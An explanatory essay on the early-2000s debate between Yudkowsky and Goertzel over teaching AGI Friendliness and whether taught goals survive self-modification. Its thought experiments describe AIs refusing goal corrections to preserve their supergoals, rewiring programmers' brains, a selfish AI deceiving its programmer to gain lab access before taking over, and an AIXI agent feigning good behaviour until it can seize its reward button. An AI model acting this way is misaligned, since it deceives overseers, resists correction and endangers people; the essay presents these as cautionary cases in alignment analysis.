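# Can an AGI learn Friendliness from experience? The debate between Yudkowsky and Goertzel

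## The two designs and how each AI was to be taught

Between 2000 and 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel argued over how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and reason across most fields as people do, that would care about human beings and keep caring as it changed. Yudkowsky used the term Friendliness for a lasting disposition to benefit human beings, and called an AI that has it a Friendly AI. Both men expected an AGI to be capable of self-modification, which means rewriting its own program, usually to become more intelligent. If each rewrite made the program better at the next one, the AGI could go very quickly from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it, which is called a hard takeoff. Nobody could count on restraining such a machine by force, so a great deal would depend on what it already cared about.

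Most of the argument took place on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky devised to measure which future technologies a person could accept calmly (Yudkowsky 2000, *Re: META*). An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky began SL4 as an offshoot of an older list, Extropians, and that AGI was its biggest subject.

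Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in July 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute planned to write its own AGI, with Yudkowsky as lead researcher, but had not started coding. Goertzel had already started coding one. After some years as a professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science, he had set up a company, Webmind Inc., to create and sell what Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, called "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". Software for predicting the financial markets was supposed to bring in money in the meantime. At its largest, the AI team had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents.

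Yudkowsky and Goertzel were in contact by the autumn of 2000. Atkins (2000), who had founded the institute with Yudkowsky, forwarded to another list a message that Goertzel had posted on SL4 on 1 October. Three weeks later Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, reported that he and Goertzel had traded comments on Friendly AI and were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read the other's design documents. Webmind Inc. ran out of money and closed on 2 April 2001. On 18 April Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, released a draft for comment. He had begun it the previous September as a small companion to a longer paper, and it had grown to twice that paper's length. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, followed on 15 June. In an endorsement printed before the preface, Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read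 in many years". By May 2002 Goertzel was working on a new system, Novamente, and had written an essay on AGI morality that set out his approach and his objections to Yudkowsky's.

### The speed of the rise

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed early on about how long a hard takeoff would last. In October 2000, Yudkowsky thought Goertzel was imagining an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and kept working within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that designers should overbuild in case it happened.

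Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, expected that someone would first build a fairly intelligent AI that people could talk to and teach. Its teachers would take it through programming languages, algorithms and data structures, and it would practise on simple programs. It would start to improve itself only after considerable experience of software engineering, and its rise to superhuman intelligence would then take "a few years, not minutes". He reasoned that an AI rewriting itself is learning a procedure, that procedure learning had needed more computing power than any other part of Webmind, and that the whole AI was one enormous procedure. Goertzel believed that Yudkowsky introduced self-modification earlier, as a way of reaching the first fairly intelligent AI, and he was not certain that this was wrong.

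Yudkowsky's worry did not depend on a confident forecast of speed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its code, not on how much it has learned about Friendliness. If AI arrived late, when computers were more powerful, a takeoff could begin while the AI was still fairly dim, and it would go faster. His example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had a tiny but real chance of taking off. He observed that the only safeguard had been the impossibility of the event, and that nothing in the program would have steered it afterwards.

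If the AI's rise in intelligence takes years, its teachers can keep teaching it throughout, and Goertzel expected AI builders to learn a good deal during that time too. If the rise takes minutes, the AI must already have what it needs to finish its moral education without its teachers.

### One supergoal, open to correction

Yudkowsky's design distinguishes a supergoal, which the AI wants for its own sake, from a subgoal, which it wants only because it serves a supergoal. Friendliness is the sole supergoal. Self-improvement, for instance, is a subgoal because the AI predicts that improving itself will produce a more effective future AI, which will do more good if it is Friendly. Friendliness never has to overrule a competing goal, because an action that does not lead to Friendliness has no appeal to the AI. Yudkowsky warned programmers against promoting any subgoal, however useful, to a supergoal.

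This system calculates how desirable an action is. For example, an AI might want a loud noise, which it values at 100 units. It has noticed that thunder follows lightning, and it is 80% confident that flashes of light cause noises. If they do, a flash produces a noise 95% of the time. Flashing its monitor is then worth 100 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 units, minus a small amount for the flash itself. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Of 100 equally likely worlds, the silence rules out the 76 in which a noise would have followed. The hypothesis is true in only 4 of the remaining 24, so the AI's confidence in it drops to 17%. The value of flashing drops too, so the AI has learned from failure without any built-in counterpart of pain.

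Subgoals correct themselves in this way because they depend on predictions. Supergoals don't, and Yudkowsky thought this was dangerous. Suppose an AI has three supergoals that it regards as correct by definition, and a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it refuses the change but only two if it allows it, so it refuses. The programmer may have excellent reasons for the deletion, but the AI has no way to treat them as reasons to allow it.

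Yudkowsky's answer was external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its present goals as an uncertain, and so correctable, estimate of what they are meant to refer to. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, a message of September 2000, he already wanted the AI to know from its first stages that a motive could be wrong. The book develops the idea by comparing ways an AI might describe its own aim. If the aim is "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains", the AI can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, a failure known as wireheading. If the aim is a fixed description of Friendliness, the AI cannot cheat like that, but it will defend the description against its own programmers. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to aim at something outside its own mind that its current description probably, but not certainly, captures well.

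An AI of this kind has its own reason to stay teachable. If a plan has a 90% chance of satisfying the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being truly Friendly. In most choices, the doubt about the description applies equally to every option, so it does not affect the decision. It matters when the AI considers cutting itself off from its programmers, because the AI does not know how the description might be wrong but can predict that it is less likely to find out without them.

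Yudkowsky warned that probabilities alone would not be enough. A system that only raises and lowers numbers attached to its goals when certain events occur is mathematically the same as one with goals of varying strength, and it may end up pursuing the events that change the numbers. The AI also needs a belief about why the programmers' words carry information. In the book, it believes that the programmers know something about Friendliness and that this knowledge causes what they type, so their statements are evidence, much as an instrument reading is.

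The book gives a worked example with invented figures. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, some action is Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. The programmer says the action is unFriendly in 9,000 of the unFriendly worlds and, by mistake, in 9 of the Friendly ones. An AI that hears "unFriendly" therefore raises its probability that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9%. The programmer's statement outweighs a strong prior opinion because the programmer would so rarely make it if it were false. Since programmers tend to speak up about bad actions, hearing nothing also raises the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly, from 90% to about 95%.

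Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular, since a young AI believes that its programmers are reliable because they told it so. He did not think this was a fatal flaw, because the AI can check their record. If one in five statements they label 99% certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will start to read "99%" as "80%". He concluded that programmers must never exaggerate to an AI, even out of fear.

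### How the programmers were to correct it

The book gives four versions of a short scene in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first, the AI has fixed supergoals and rejects the programmer's protest because changing its goals would mean fewer copies. In the second, the programmers have patched the AI, and it decides that its real purpose is to make them satisfied with its goals, which it can best do by rewiring their brains. In the third, it accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest. In the fourth, the AI has external reference semantics, some cautionary rules and practice with similar cases. It recalls that it has misunderstood goals before, reckons that a few seconds' delay would do very little harm compared with a mistake, and asks whether the programmer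 really meant copies. When the programmer reacts with horror, the AI strengthens the habits that led it to ask, then asks what the instruction did mean.

This corrects the AI's goals, but Yudkowsky thought an AGI would eventually need to accept deeper corrections too, an ability he called causal validity semantics. An AI with this ability regards its whole goal system, including the code, as the result of a chain of causes that began with its programmers' intentions. It treats anything that interfered along the chain, such as a typo, a bug or a bad design, as an error to undo. It could then agree that its own architecture was a mistake and help replace it.

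Teaching this idea could start with a simple typing error. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then sends a correction and explains the mistake. The AI can learn from the difference between the two messages that there is an intention behind the keystrokes, and that the keystrokes can fail to match it. Later lessons would deal with decisions that the programmers had based on false beliefs, and then with flaws in their moral reasoning, which they and the AI would explore in philosophical conversation. Yudkowsky thought that once the structure was in place, teaching the content of Friendliness would be much like teaching any other skill. Experience would provide material for new concepts and fill out the sketchy ones that the programmers had supplied.

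The structure had to come first. The AI would need external reference semantics once it could resist changes to its goals or think of doing so, and causal validity semantics once it could understand its own architecture. Yudkowsky advised commercial projects to install each feature one stage before it was needed. The design existed only on paper. He said he had taken the probabilities "out of a hat", and he called his conclusions about causal validity very tentative. Yudkowsky (2002) kept the central idea, writing in *Re: AI: This is how we do it* that people can imagine a programmer saying "Oops", and that a Friendly AI needs to understand that too.

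### Goertzel's systems: Webmind and Novamente

Webmind was a network of nodes and links in which many small programs formed associations, drew inferences and set goals. It started with a few basic goals: to make users happy, to keep memory use below the danger level and to create new information. It was to generate other goals from these. Goertzel's design, unlike Yudkowsky's, allowed the new goals to stand above the existing ones as well as below them.

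Goertzel stressed that a completed Webmind would begin as an infant and need close teaching. The team had designed a "Baby Webmind" interface with a chat window, buttons for reward and punishment, a way for people to enter their emotions, and a display of the system's own. The system's first world would be a collection of computer files. Its main goal was to be happy, as measured by a component called the Happiness FeelingNode. This measure rose with happiness in the people it dealt with, interesting discoveries, and tokens from the reward button. Its makers would adjust this list by hand as the system matured. Human happiness was therefore part of the system's motivation, but Goertzel's April 2001 account contains no worked-out plan for moral teaching or for keeping the motivation scheme intact through self-modification. The system was also not ready to be taught. The engine was at version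 0.5, and the team was redesigning its core because it ran too slowly and used too much memory.

Novamente came with a plan for moral teaching. Goertzel (2002) described a component called the PleasureNode, loosely equivalent to the signals that feed pleasure into the human brain. The system's simplest goal is to increase this node's satisfaction. Because different activities bring satisfaction over different lengths of time, this goal leads to many subgoals, some with no obvious connection to pleasure.

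Goertzel sorted the values he wanted an AGI to hold into Easy and Hard, according to how easily he thought a programmer could build them in. The Easy ones are abstract enough for a program to measure mathematically. Novamente's PleasureNode responded to three: the creation of new patterns, the diversity of the patterns the system knew, and the preservation of old patterns that had been valuable to it. He also found that early prototypes needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy. A mature mind might work out that exhausting its memory is bad because it would eventually harm others, but a prototype had to treat it as bad from the start.

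The Hard values concern life and happiness. Goertzel could not write code telling Novamente to feel pleasure when people were happy, because Novamente had no concept of a happy person. Human infants, by contrast, start with brain circuitry for tasks such as recognising faces. He thought an AGI would have to develop these concepts through its own experience, and that by then it would be hard to modify. A concept in Novamente was spread across many nodes and links and the activity they set off. A programmer who wanted to connect "human happiness" to the PleasureNode would first have to find the concept, and might alter it in making the connection. Goertzel also suspected that the system would undo such late changes when it modified itself.

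That left training, in which teachers would directly raise the pleasure the system felt when it was in the company of living things and happy people. After enough repetitions, it should come to value them. The method required senses that could detect signs of life and emotion. Novamente lacked these, and Goertzel had put off work on them for at least a couple of years. He saw a real risk that, if this work was neglected, an AGI might reach superhuman intelligence in mathematics or weather analysis without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy.

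### Two plans for teaching

Yudkowsky's design included moral teaching, although people often summarise the debate by saying that Goertzel trusted such teaching and Yudkowsky rejected it. Goertzel's early description of Friendly AI may show how that impression arises. In April 2001, just before the draft came out, Goertzel thought the idea was that an AI would rewrite its code but leave unchanged the portion requiring it to be friendly. A year later, having read the book, he wrote that Yudkowsky had realised Friendliness was too subtle to program in as a set of rules, and that the AGI would have to learn it from human beings, shut off from the internet until it understood well enough. Goertzel also referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a fuller treatment of the kind of moral training he had in mind.

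Both designs rely on experiential learning, or learning from interaction and feedback, and both fail without good teachers. A teacher who rewards Novamente gives it some of what it already wants, in the hope that it will come to value whatever was present at the time. A programmer who corrects Yudkowsky's AI instead gives it evidence about a goal it already has but does not fully understand. Yudkowsky put the taught value at the top of the goal system and derived everything else from it. Goertzel wanted broad, wired-in values at the top and taught ones such as "be good to humans" further down, because he doubted that anything so specific could stay at the top for long once an AGI began to rewrite itself.

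## Would a taught goal survive self-modification?

Yudkowsky thought that a goal as specific as Friendliness could remain an AI's top goal because an AI that rewrites itself chooses each change according to the goals it has at the time. If Friendliness is its only supergoal, it has no reason to make a change that would leave it less Friendly. In February 2002, Yudkowsky even worried on the Extropians list that, without extra machinery for admitting mistakes, an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", including goals that any person could see were wrong.

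Yudkowsky was answering a list member called Zero Powers, who thought that nobody could impose friendliness on a superior intelligence. Zero Powers pointed out that humans inherited a desire for sex because it led to children, but now pursue sex without having children. Yudkowsky replied that people had inherited the desire without the reason for it, so nothing in their motives stopped them from using contraception to separate the two. He added that they had also inherited an ability to argue about morality and adopt new moral views, which modern knowledge had made far more powerful. He thought that how a system changes matters more in the long run than how it starts. By this reasoning, a Friendly AI would need to know the purpose of its goals and have sound ways of revising them.

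### Indifference as an attractor

In January 2001, Goertzel guessed that AIs would become indifferent to humans as they changed, even if programmers had made the first ones warm and friendly. He thought indifference might be an attractor, a state that a changing system tends to settle into from many starting points, which together form its basin of attraction. In his online journal, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) drew on his experiments with genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary and select candidate solutions over many generations. The starting population had made little difference to the result. If indifference had a larger basin than friendliness, random variation would soon bring most AIs to it.

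Yudkowsky asked what force would create such an attractor. He supposed Goertzel was imagining AIs that killed and devoured one another until none had energy to spare for humans. Goertzel instead expected most AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people, just as most people find other people more interesting than computers or animals. He thought AIs would care increasingly about success among their peers and about creating knowledge. If Friendliness was one weighted goal among many, its weight would, in his view, gradually fall until Friendliness was perhaps "number 5,347 on their priority list".

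Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would evolve in the way Goertzel described. Evolution requires imperfect copies, but a Friendly AI might see no reason to copy itself, and he saw no reason why it would let its Friendliness system change in the copies if it did. Goertzel answered that it might do so to improve. An AI that could not predict the effects of a modification might try it on a clone of itself and see how the clone turned out. Yudkowsky thought designers should shape the selection so that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help would want to keep their offspring Friendly. Goertzel agreed that those AIs probably would, but doubted that the ninety-ninth generation after them would still want to.

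Goertzel's account of a fading weight fits an AI with several independent goals, as Webmind had. It fits Yudkowsky's design less well, because an interest in other AIs would be a subgoal there, worth only as much as the Friendliness it was likely to produce. The trial clone objection is harder to dismiss. An AI whose only supergoal was Friendliness would have to use its own idea of Friendliness to judge whether its clone was still Friendly. If that idea was slightly wrong, it might approve a clone whose idea was slightly worse.

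### Errors that build up

In March 2002, Goertzel made faulty judgement his main argument. In *Novamente goal system*, a draft book section, Goertzel (2002) first granted that Novamente could come close to Yudkowsky's hierarchy. Its programmers could keep feeding activation to a goal node named MaximizeFriendliness, so that the system always pursued it. They could also encourage links that represented other goals as subgoals of that node.

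Goertzel doubted that a taught goal would survive repeated self-modification, because it could change gradually, a problem called goal drift. Suppose the AI makes a small mistake in rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It then bases its next rewrite on this less accurate idea of Friendliness. Goertzel thought that such a mistake was almost inevitable at some point, and that nobody knew how likely these mistakes were to build up. The AI's idea of Friendliness might also shift little by little through rewrites that all seemed successful.

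A programmer might try to prevent drift by giving the AI another goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. Goertzel thought this would be extremely difficult, because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. The node for Friendliness could look the same after the AI rewrote itself, but if its concepts of harm and happiness had changed, Friendliness would mean something different. A superhuman AI might discover how to hold a meaning constant, but by then its idea of Friendliness might already have drifted from its programmers'.

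Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered this post on SL4. He had already considered the problem in a September 2000 reply to Matt Gingell, where he agreed that changes "will build up" if only inertia holds an AI's motives in place. His remedy was external reference semantics, which has the AI aim at something outside its own mind. He wanted programmers to be able to tell it, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger." This required a target that people could point to. Yudkowsky thought the central examples of friendly motives lay close enough together for this to be possible, at least in theory. Gingell suspected that friendly and unfriendly motives were so tangled that one small step could lead anywhere.

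Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference correction could make. Suppose each rewrite adds 0.01 to the error in the AI's idea of Friendliness, and that an error of 1.0 means the idea has nothing left in common with the original. Without correction, the error reaches 1.0 after 100 rewrites. If each rewrite first removes a fifth of the existing error, the error levels off at 0.05, where the amount removed equals the 0.01 added.

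This works only if the AI compares itself with a standard that doesn't change. If the standard moves by 0.01 per rewrite in the same direction as the AI's idea, the two always match. The AI therefore finds nothing to correct, and the true error reaches 1.0 after 100 rewrites, as it would have without correction. A standard that moves more slowly only slows the growth of the error. At 0.002 per rewrite, the error reaches 1.0 after 480 rewrites.

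| | Error after 10 rewrites | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correction, fixed standard | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correction, standard moves 0.002 per rewrite | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Correction, standard moves 0.01 per rewrite | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures assume that every error points the same way. Errors in random directions would partly cancel out. But if poorer judgement led to larger mistakes, as Goertzel feared, the total error would grow faster than the figures show.

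Yudkowsky and Goertzel both looked for the standard outside the AI. For Yudkowsky, it was what the programmers had been trying to convey. That is a fact about the past, so it does not change when the AI rewrites itself. But the AI has to interpret the evidence for that fact using concepts that may have changed.

Goertzel suggested that an AI would be more likely to keep a human idea of Friendliness if it lived among Friendly humans. People who interact often tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, which he considered a key aspect of culture. He thought such contact might be the only way to keep Novamente's idea of Friendliness acceptable to humans, but added that it was "not a demonstrable panacea". However, people who lived alongside a superhuman AI might adopt its idea of Friendliness, and the human standard would then drift too.

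Yudkowsky later allowed for a period of drift. The forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes an essay of his in which an AI at first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may change along the way. Once it is intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its rewrites, its values freeze. The danger Goertzel described would then be greatest early on, but any error that remained when the values froze would be permanent. The post also quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that later modifications are unlikely to preserve objectives that are only implicit in a program's structure. Novamente's learned values would have been implicit in this way, since the system spread each concept over many nodes and links.

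### Drift or choice

Yudkowsky objected to calling the process drift. On 3 May 2002, in an SL4 discussion of "supergoal stability", he quoted Goertzel's view that an AI's goals belong to a complex nonlinear system whose stability is very hard to predict from first principles. Goertzel compared such systems to the weather. He said that rough arguments about the weather's stability were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known, and that even afterwards nobody could predict the stability of a particular weather system in detail. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

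Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI is a mind making choices. If a finished one seemed to be only a complex nonlinear system, rather than a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself, its design had failed. Designers who thought of self-improvement as random drift would overlook "the forces that make it more than random drift", and he did not think those forces would appear by themselves. Comparing the AI to a human who reasons about morality could also mislead designers, because they would expect behaviour they had not yet built into it.

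The weather is a poor comparison in one respect. A working Friendly AI would do something like checking itself against a target and correcting its course, and nothing in a storm does that. But Yudkowsky was describing an AI whose designers had already succeeded, and Goertzel doubted that designers could know in advance whether they would succeed. A mind can also choose each change carefully and still drift if the standard it uses to judge the changes is slightly wrong.

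### Abstract values and specific ones

Goertzel's other argument that spring was about where a value sits in the mind. His dual network model describes a mind as a hierarchy joined to a web of associations, with more abstract concepts controlling the ones below them. He believed that this structure was an attractor for complex systems. Yudkowsky's design put a fairly concrete value, being good to humans, above broader ones such as creating new ideas. Goertzel expected self-modification to soon reorganize that hierarchy into a dual network. He warned that builders who started with Friendliness at the top were "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval of the value hierarchy".

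Goertzel found some support in human cultures for the idea that general values are more durable than particular rules. Nearly all cultures value human life, but they disagree about capital punishment and abortion. An AGI built on quite different principles from the human brain would have even less reason to arrive at a particular culture's rules. The comparison has limits, since no culture has been able to inspect and rewrite its members' minds to keep its rules the same. Goertzel called the dual network a hypothesis and admitted that nobody had a theory for calculating the odds. He considered an upheaval extremely likely and thought Yudkowsky considered it fairly unlikely.

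Yudkowsky had raised a related worry himself in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, a message to the Extropians list (Yudkowsky, 2000). He imagined an AI that treats all its tasks as subgoals of Friendliness. Most of these tasks have nothing to do with Friendliness from moment to moment. For example, the best way to play chess is the same for a friendly AI and a hostile one. The AI would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals, while Friendliness stayed "crystalline and brittle". Yudkowsky asked whether later versions of the AI might then give priority to the subgoals. Dan Fabulich answered that they would, and that this was desirable because the AI's true goal should be the truth. Fabulich thus accepted that Friendliness could lose its priority, which Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

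Yudkowsky replied to the dual network objection on 6 May 2002 in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, arguing that Goertzel had confused two kinds of order. Concepts can be ordered by how general they are, and goals by which ones serve others, but the two orders need not match. Buying furniture is a more general idea than pleasing one's grandmother, yet a person may buy furniture to please her.

Yudkowsky added that people's goals tend to involve what psychologists call basic-level categories, which are usually the most general categories that a person can picture or handle in a single way. "Chair" is a standard example, more specific than "furniture" but more general than "kitchen chair". He thought that much of Friendliness was at this level for human beings, and that an AI might come to see it in the same way. Even if the central concepts of Friendliness remained highly abstract, he saw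 no great difficulty in stabilising them. The AI would need known links from these concepts to concrete things it could sense and act on, and feedback on how it applied them, perhaps only from a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

Yudkowsky's reply gives a good reason to doubt Goertzel's assumption that a value must be abstract to control other values. It answers less well the prediction that repeated self-modification will rearrange the hierarchy. A button also keeps a concept stable only while someone reliable presses it and the AI still gives weight to the answer.

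The links to concrete things may have mattered more. Two days earlier, in a discussion of concepts, Yudkowsky had told Goertzel that he was "doing everything wrong" in Novamente. Its thoughts were made of propositions, and in Yudkowsky's opinion its concepts had no internal structure. He believed that human concepts depend on mental imagery, which works much like the senses. If so, Goertzel's argument that a concept changes its meaning whenever its neighbours change would apply most strongly to a system like Novamente, because a concept rooted in perception would have something besides its neighbours to hold it in place. However, Yudkowsky did not apply this criticism to goal drift. *Patterns and intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), an earlier message about Novamente, also dealt with its general theory. Goertzel measured a pattern by how much it simplified a description, and Yudkowsky by how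 much computation it saved.

In *I've just read Ben's article*, Philip Sutton, an environmental consultant, suggested that a value might have lasting effects even if it did not survive. Values present from the start would shape what a young AGI learned, and some of the results might remain after the AGI had removed the values. Sutton agreed with Goertzel about putting general values at the top, but wanted builders to find ways to wire in the important values that Goertzel considered too hard. Goertzel gave his own Hard values "at least a prayer of survival" if more abstract values stood above them. A decade later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness.

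### Voluntary Joyous Growth

Goertzel (2004) proposed the Principle of Joyous Growth in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, an SL4 message of 2 February. He thought the principle was abstract enough to last. It favours more positive experience for sentient minds and more growth in the world. He included growth because a universe devoted only to pleasure might end as one mindless, unending thrill. At the time, he considered Friendly AI a specific ethical system broadly compatible with the principle. He thought an AI would need a solid grounding in the principle as well to keep a desirable ethical position through repeated self-modification.

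Two weeks later, Goertzel (2004) described a conflict in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, an essay about the vast changes he expected from AGI and other technologies. He wrote that joyous growth by itself was "definitely not Friendly in the Yudkowskian sense". Because humans are far from maximally happy, an AI following the principle might painlessly remove them and use their matter and energy for happier, more productive minds. Goertzel therefore added choice and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

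Choice gives human beings some protection, but the AI must balance it against happiness and growth. When the wishes of two beings conflict, the AI is to favour the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. A superhuman mind would have an advantage over a human one in such a dispute. Goertzel considered putting choice first and using the other two values only to settle conflicts. He preferred to balance all three, because minds that could always have their way might choose to be unhappy and stagnant forever.

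Goertzel wanted builders to build ethical principles into an AGI's architecture as well as teach it to behave ethically. He also thought some principles were "universal attractors", patterns that arise in many complex systems under many conditions. For example, growth leads to more growth, and joyful creatures tend to produce other joyful creatures. He thought an AI would be more likely to keep such a principle as it rewrote itself than to keep a rule against killing humans or the "complex and messy" network of human moral feeling.

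Even if Goertzel was right that simple, abstract goals tend to survive self-modification, such goals could be dangerous. He thought that a lust for power, if someone programmed it into an AI, would probably persist for the same reason. A general principle can also survive while its consequences for human beings change completely. Goertzel expected the practical results of Voluntary Joyous Growth to be radically different after the changes he foresaw, and he thought it unreasonable to ask future minds to follow a particular judgement about a particular situation. Yudkowsky, however, wanted a goal that would go on benefiting human beings.

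Yudkowsky had commented by email on a draft of the essay and felt that it did not do his theory justice. Goertzel was still not certain he understood the theory, so he directed several of his criticisms at a similar position he named "Humane AI", in which an AI takes its values from what people wish they were like. Goertzel doubted that those wishes were good enough. He thought most people would probably want to keep their belief in God, which he regarded as ethically undesirable. Asking instead what people would wish if they were wiser would require a further standard for what counts as wiser.

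Yudkowsky does not appear to have replied to the finished essay on SL4. In May 2004, however, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something close to the version Goertzel had questioned. An AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. The standard for "wiser" would come from people's own wishes about how they should change and which of their desires should count. The extrapolated wishes might not agree enough to guide an AI, and in that case Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

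By this time Yudkowsky considered goal stability the easier part of the problem. He wrote that keeping a well-specified goal constant through self-modification was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but he gave no demonstration. In 2001 he had suggested that Goertzel use directed evolution to keep AIs Friendly. He now listed it among the ways to wipe out the human species, as an example of self-modification that leaves the result to probability and holds no goal constant. He thought it was harder to find a kind of goal that would not destroy humanity when an AI pursued it faithfully. If the goal was to have people press a reward button, like the one on Webmind's interface, the AI might keep that goal perfectly and fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

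## Would the builders notice a failure in time?

Goertzel expected people to learn much more about AI morality, including goal drift, once they had young AGIs to study. Yudkowsky made his fullest objection to this in a long post on the AGI mailing list, which was separate from SL4. The post probably dates from early 2003 and refers back to his December 2002 debate about reinforcement learning with Bill Hibbard, a scientist in Wisconsin.

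Yudkowsky had tried to summarize Goertzel's view. On that view, programmers teach an AI morality by giving it the right feedback, and they learn about the deep issues of AI morality by raising it. Nobody can realistically work out an elaborate theory in advance, but an informal one is enough to start with, and builders will learn the rest from experience. The hardest problem is making an AI at all, so builders should concentrate on that.

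Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it missed "the extent of my uncertainty". He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough to produce an AGI that benefited both humans and AGIs. He could not yet tell whether builders needed a systematic theory to proceed safely, or whether anyone knew enough to write one, and he expected to find out by experimenting with AGI systems. Shane Legg, another member of the list, had more hope than Goertzel of learning about AGI through mathematics. Goertzel thought mathematics would become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work.

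Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was still relying on experience to learn whether he needed a theory. Yudkowsky argued that some basic mistakes would produce an AI that behaved just as its programmers expected until it was too late to correct. During such a silent failure, the programmers might solve real problems and feel very enthusiastic about their progress.

### The selfish AI

Yudkowsky gave the example of a programmer who mistakenly believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AGI's intelligence can grow no faster than linearly. The programmer therefore builds an AI that cares only about itself. While the AI is young, it gets most of its information from the programmer, who tells it that cooperation serves its interests and punishes it when it does not cooperate. Under these conditions cooperation does serve its interests, so the AI behaves well for the reason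 the programmer expects.

Once it is intelligent enough, the AI realises that the programmer is wrong. A selfish superintelligence would gain more by turning human beings into computing material than by trading with them, and its intelligence can grow much faster than he thinks. It also understands deception, because when the programmer taught it why selfish agents cooperate, he had to explain that some forms of cooperation guard against deception. To deceive him, the AI describes a future economy, reaching beyond the solar system, in which humans and AIs both grow rich. It knows that he expects it to become at most about as clever as Einstein, so it offers to design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the solar system into computers. Yudkowsky thought this would take much less than a year, but chose that figure to allow for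 Goertzel's slower forecast.

The young AI in this story is not lying. A programmer who could read its motives would be satisfied, because he would find the selfishness he meant to build. Reading its motives would help only someone who already knew that selfishness was dangerous.

Goertzel wanted Novamente to take pleasure in the happiness of others, not to be purely selfish, so the story is not a direct prediction about his project. But a similar mistake could occur there. Teachers who raised the system's pleasure whenever it was with happy people might teach it to value smiles and laughter instead of happiness. They would see no difference until the system found a way to produce smiles without happiness.

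### AIXI as a test

Yudkowsky complained that people could always defend an informal design by appealing to some feature it would have later. When he tried to explain to Hibbard why reinforcement alone would not produce Friendliness, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was leaving out a solution to temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Yudkowsky wanted a test case to which nobody could add features mid-argument, so he chose AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent.

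*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) builds AIXI from two older theories. Decision theory tells an agent how to act when it knows the probabilities of its actions' possible results. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities when the agent does not know them. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then uses these programs to predict the results of its possible actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

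No computer can carry out this calculation, so Hutter defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length *l* that run within a time *t*. Its computing time is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, so each extra bit doubles that time. With a limit of 100 bits, 2^*l* is about 1.3 × 10^30. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one contributor explained that AIXItl essentially tries every program of the permitted length and runs the best one, which makes it a poor way to create a real AGI. Another thought the problem was less severe than it looked.

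Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to imagine applying his own strategy for moral teaching to AIXI. He asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that the result would wipe out humanity and Goertzel had not spotted this. Goertzel would not have to stop work on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

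He did not give the demonstration in that post, but a simple example shows how it might work. Suppose AIXI's trainers press a reward button on 90% of steps. If AIXI seized the button, it could have a reward on every step, but if it tried and failed, it would never have another. If it must choose once and for all between pleasing its trainers and trying to seize the button, it does better to please them as long as its chance of seizing the button is below 90%. It therefore behaves perfectly when its chance is 80% but tries to seize the button when its chance is 91%, although its goal has not changed. If it could wait for a better chance, it might behave well for longer.

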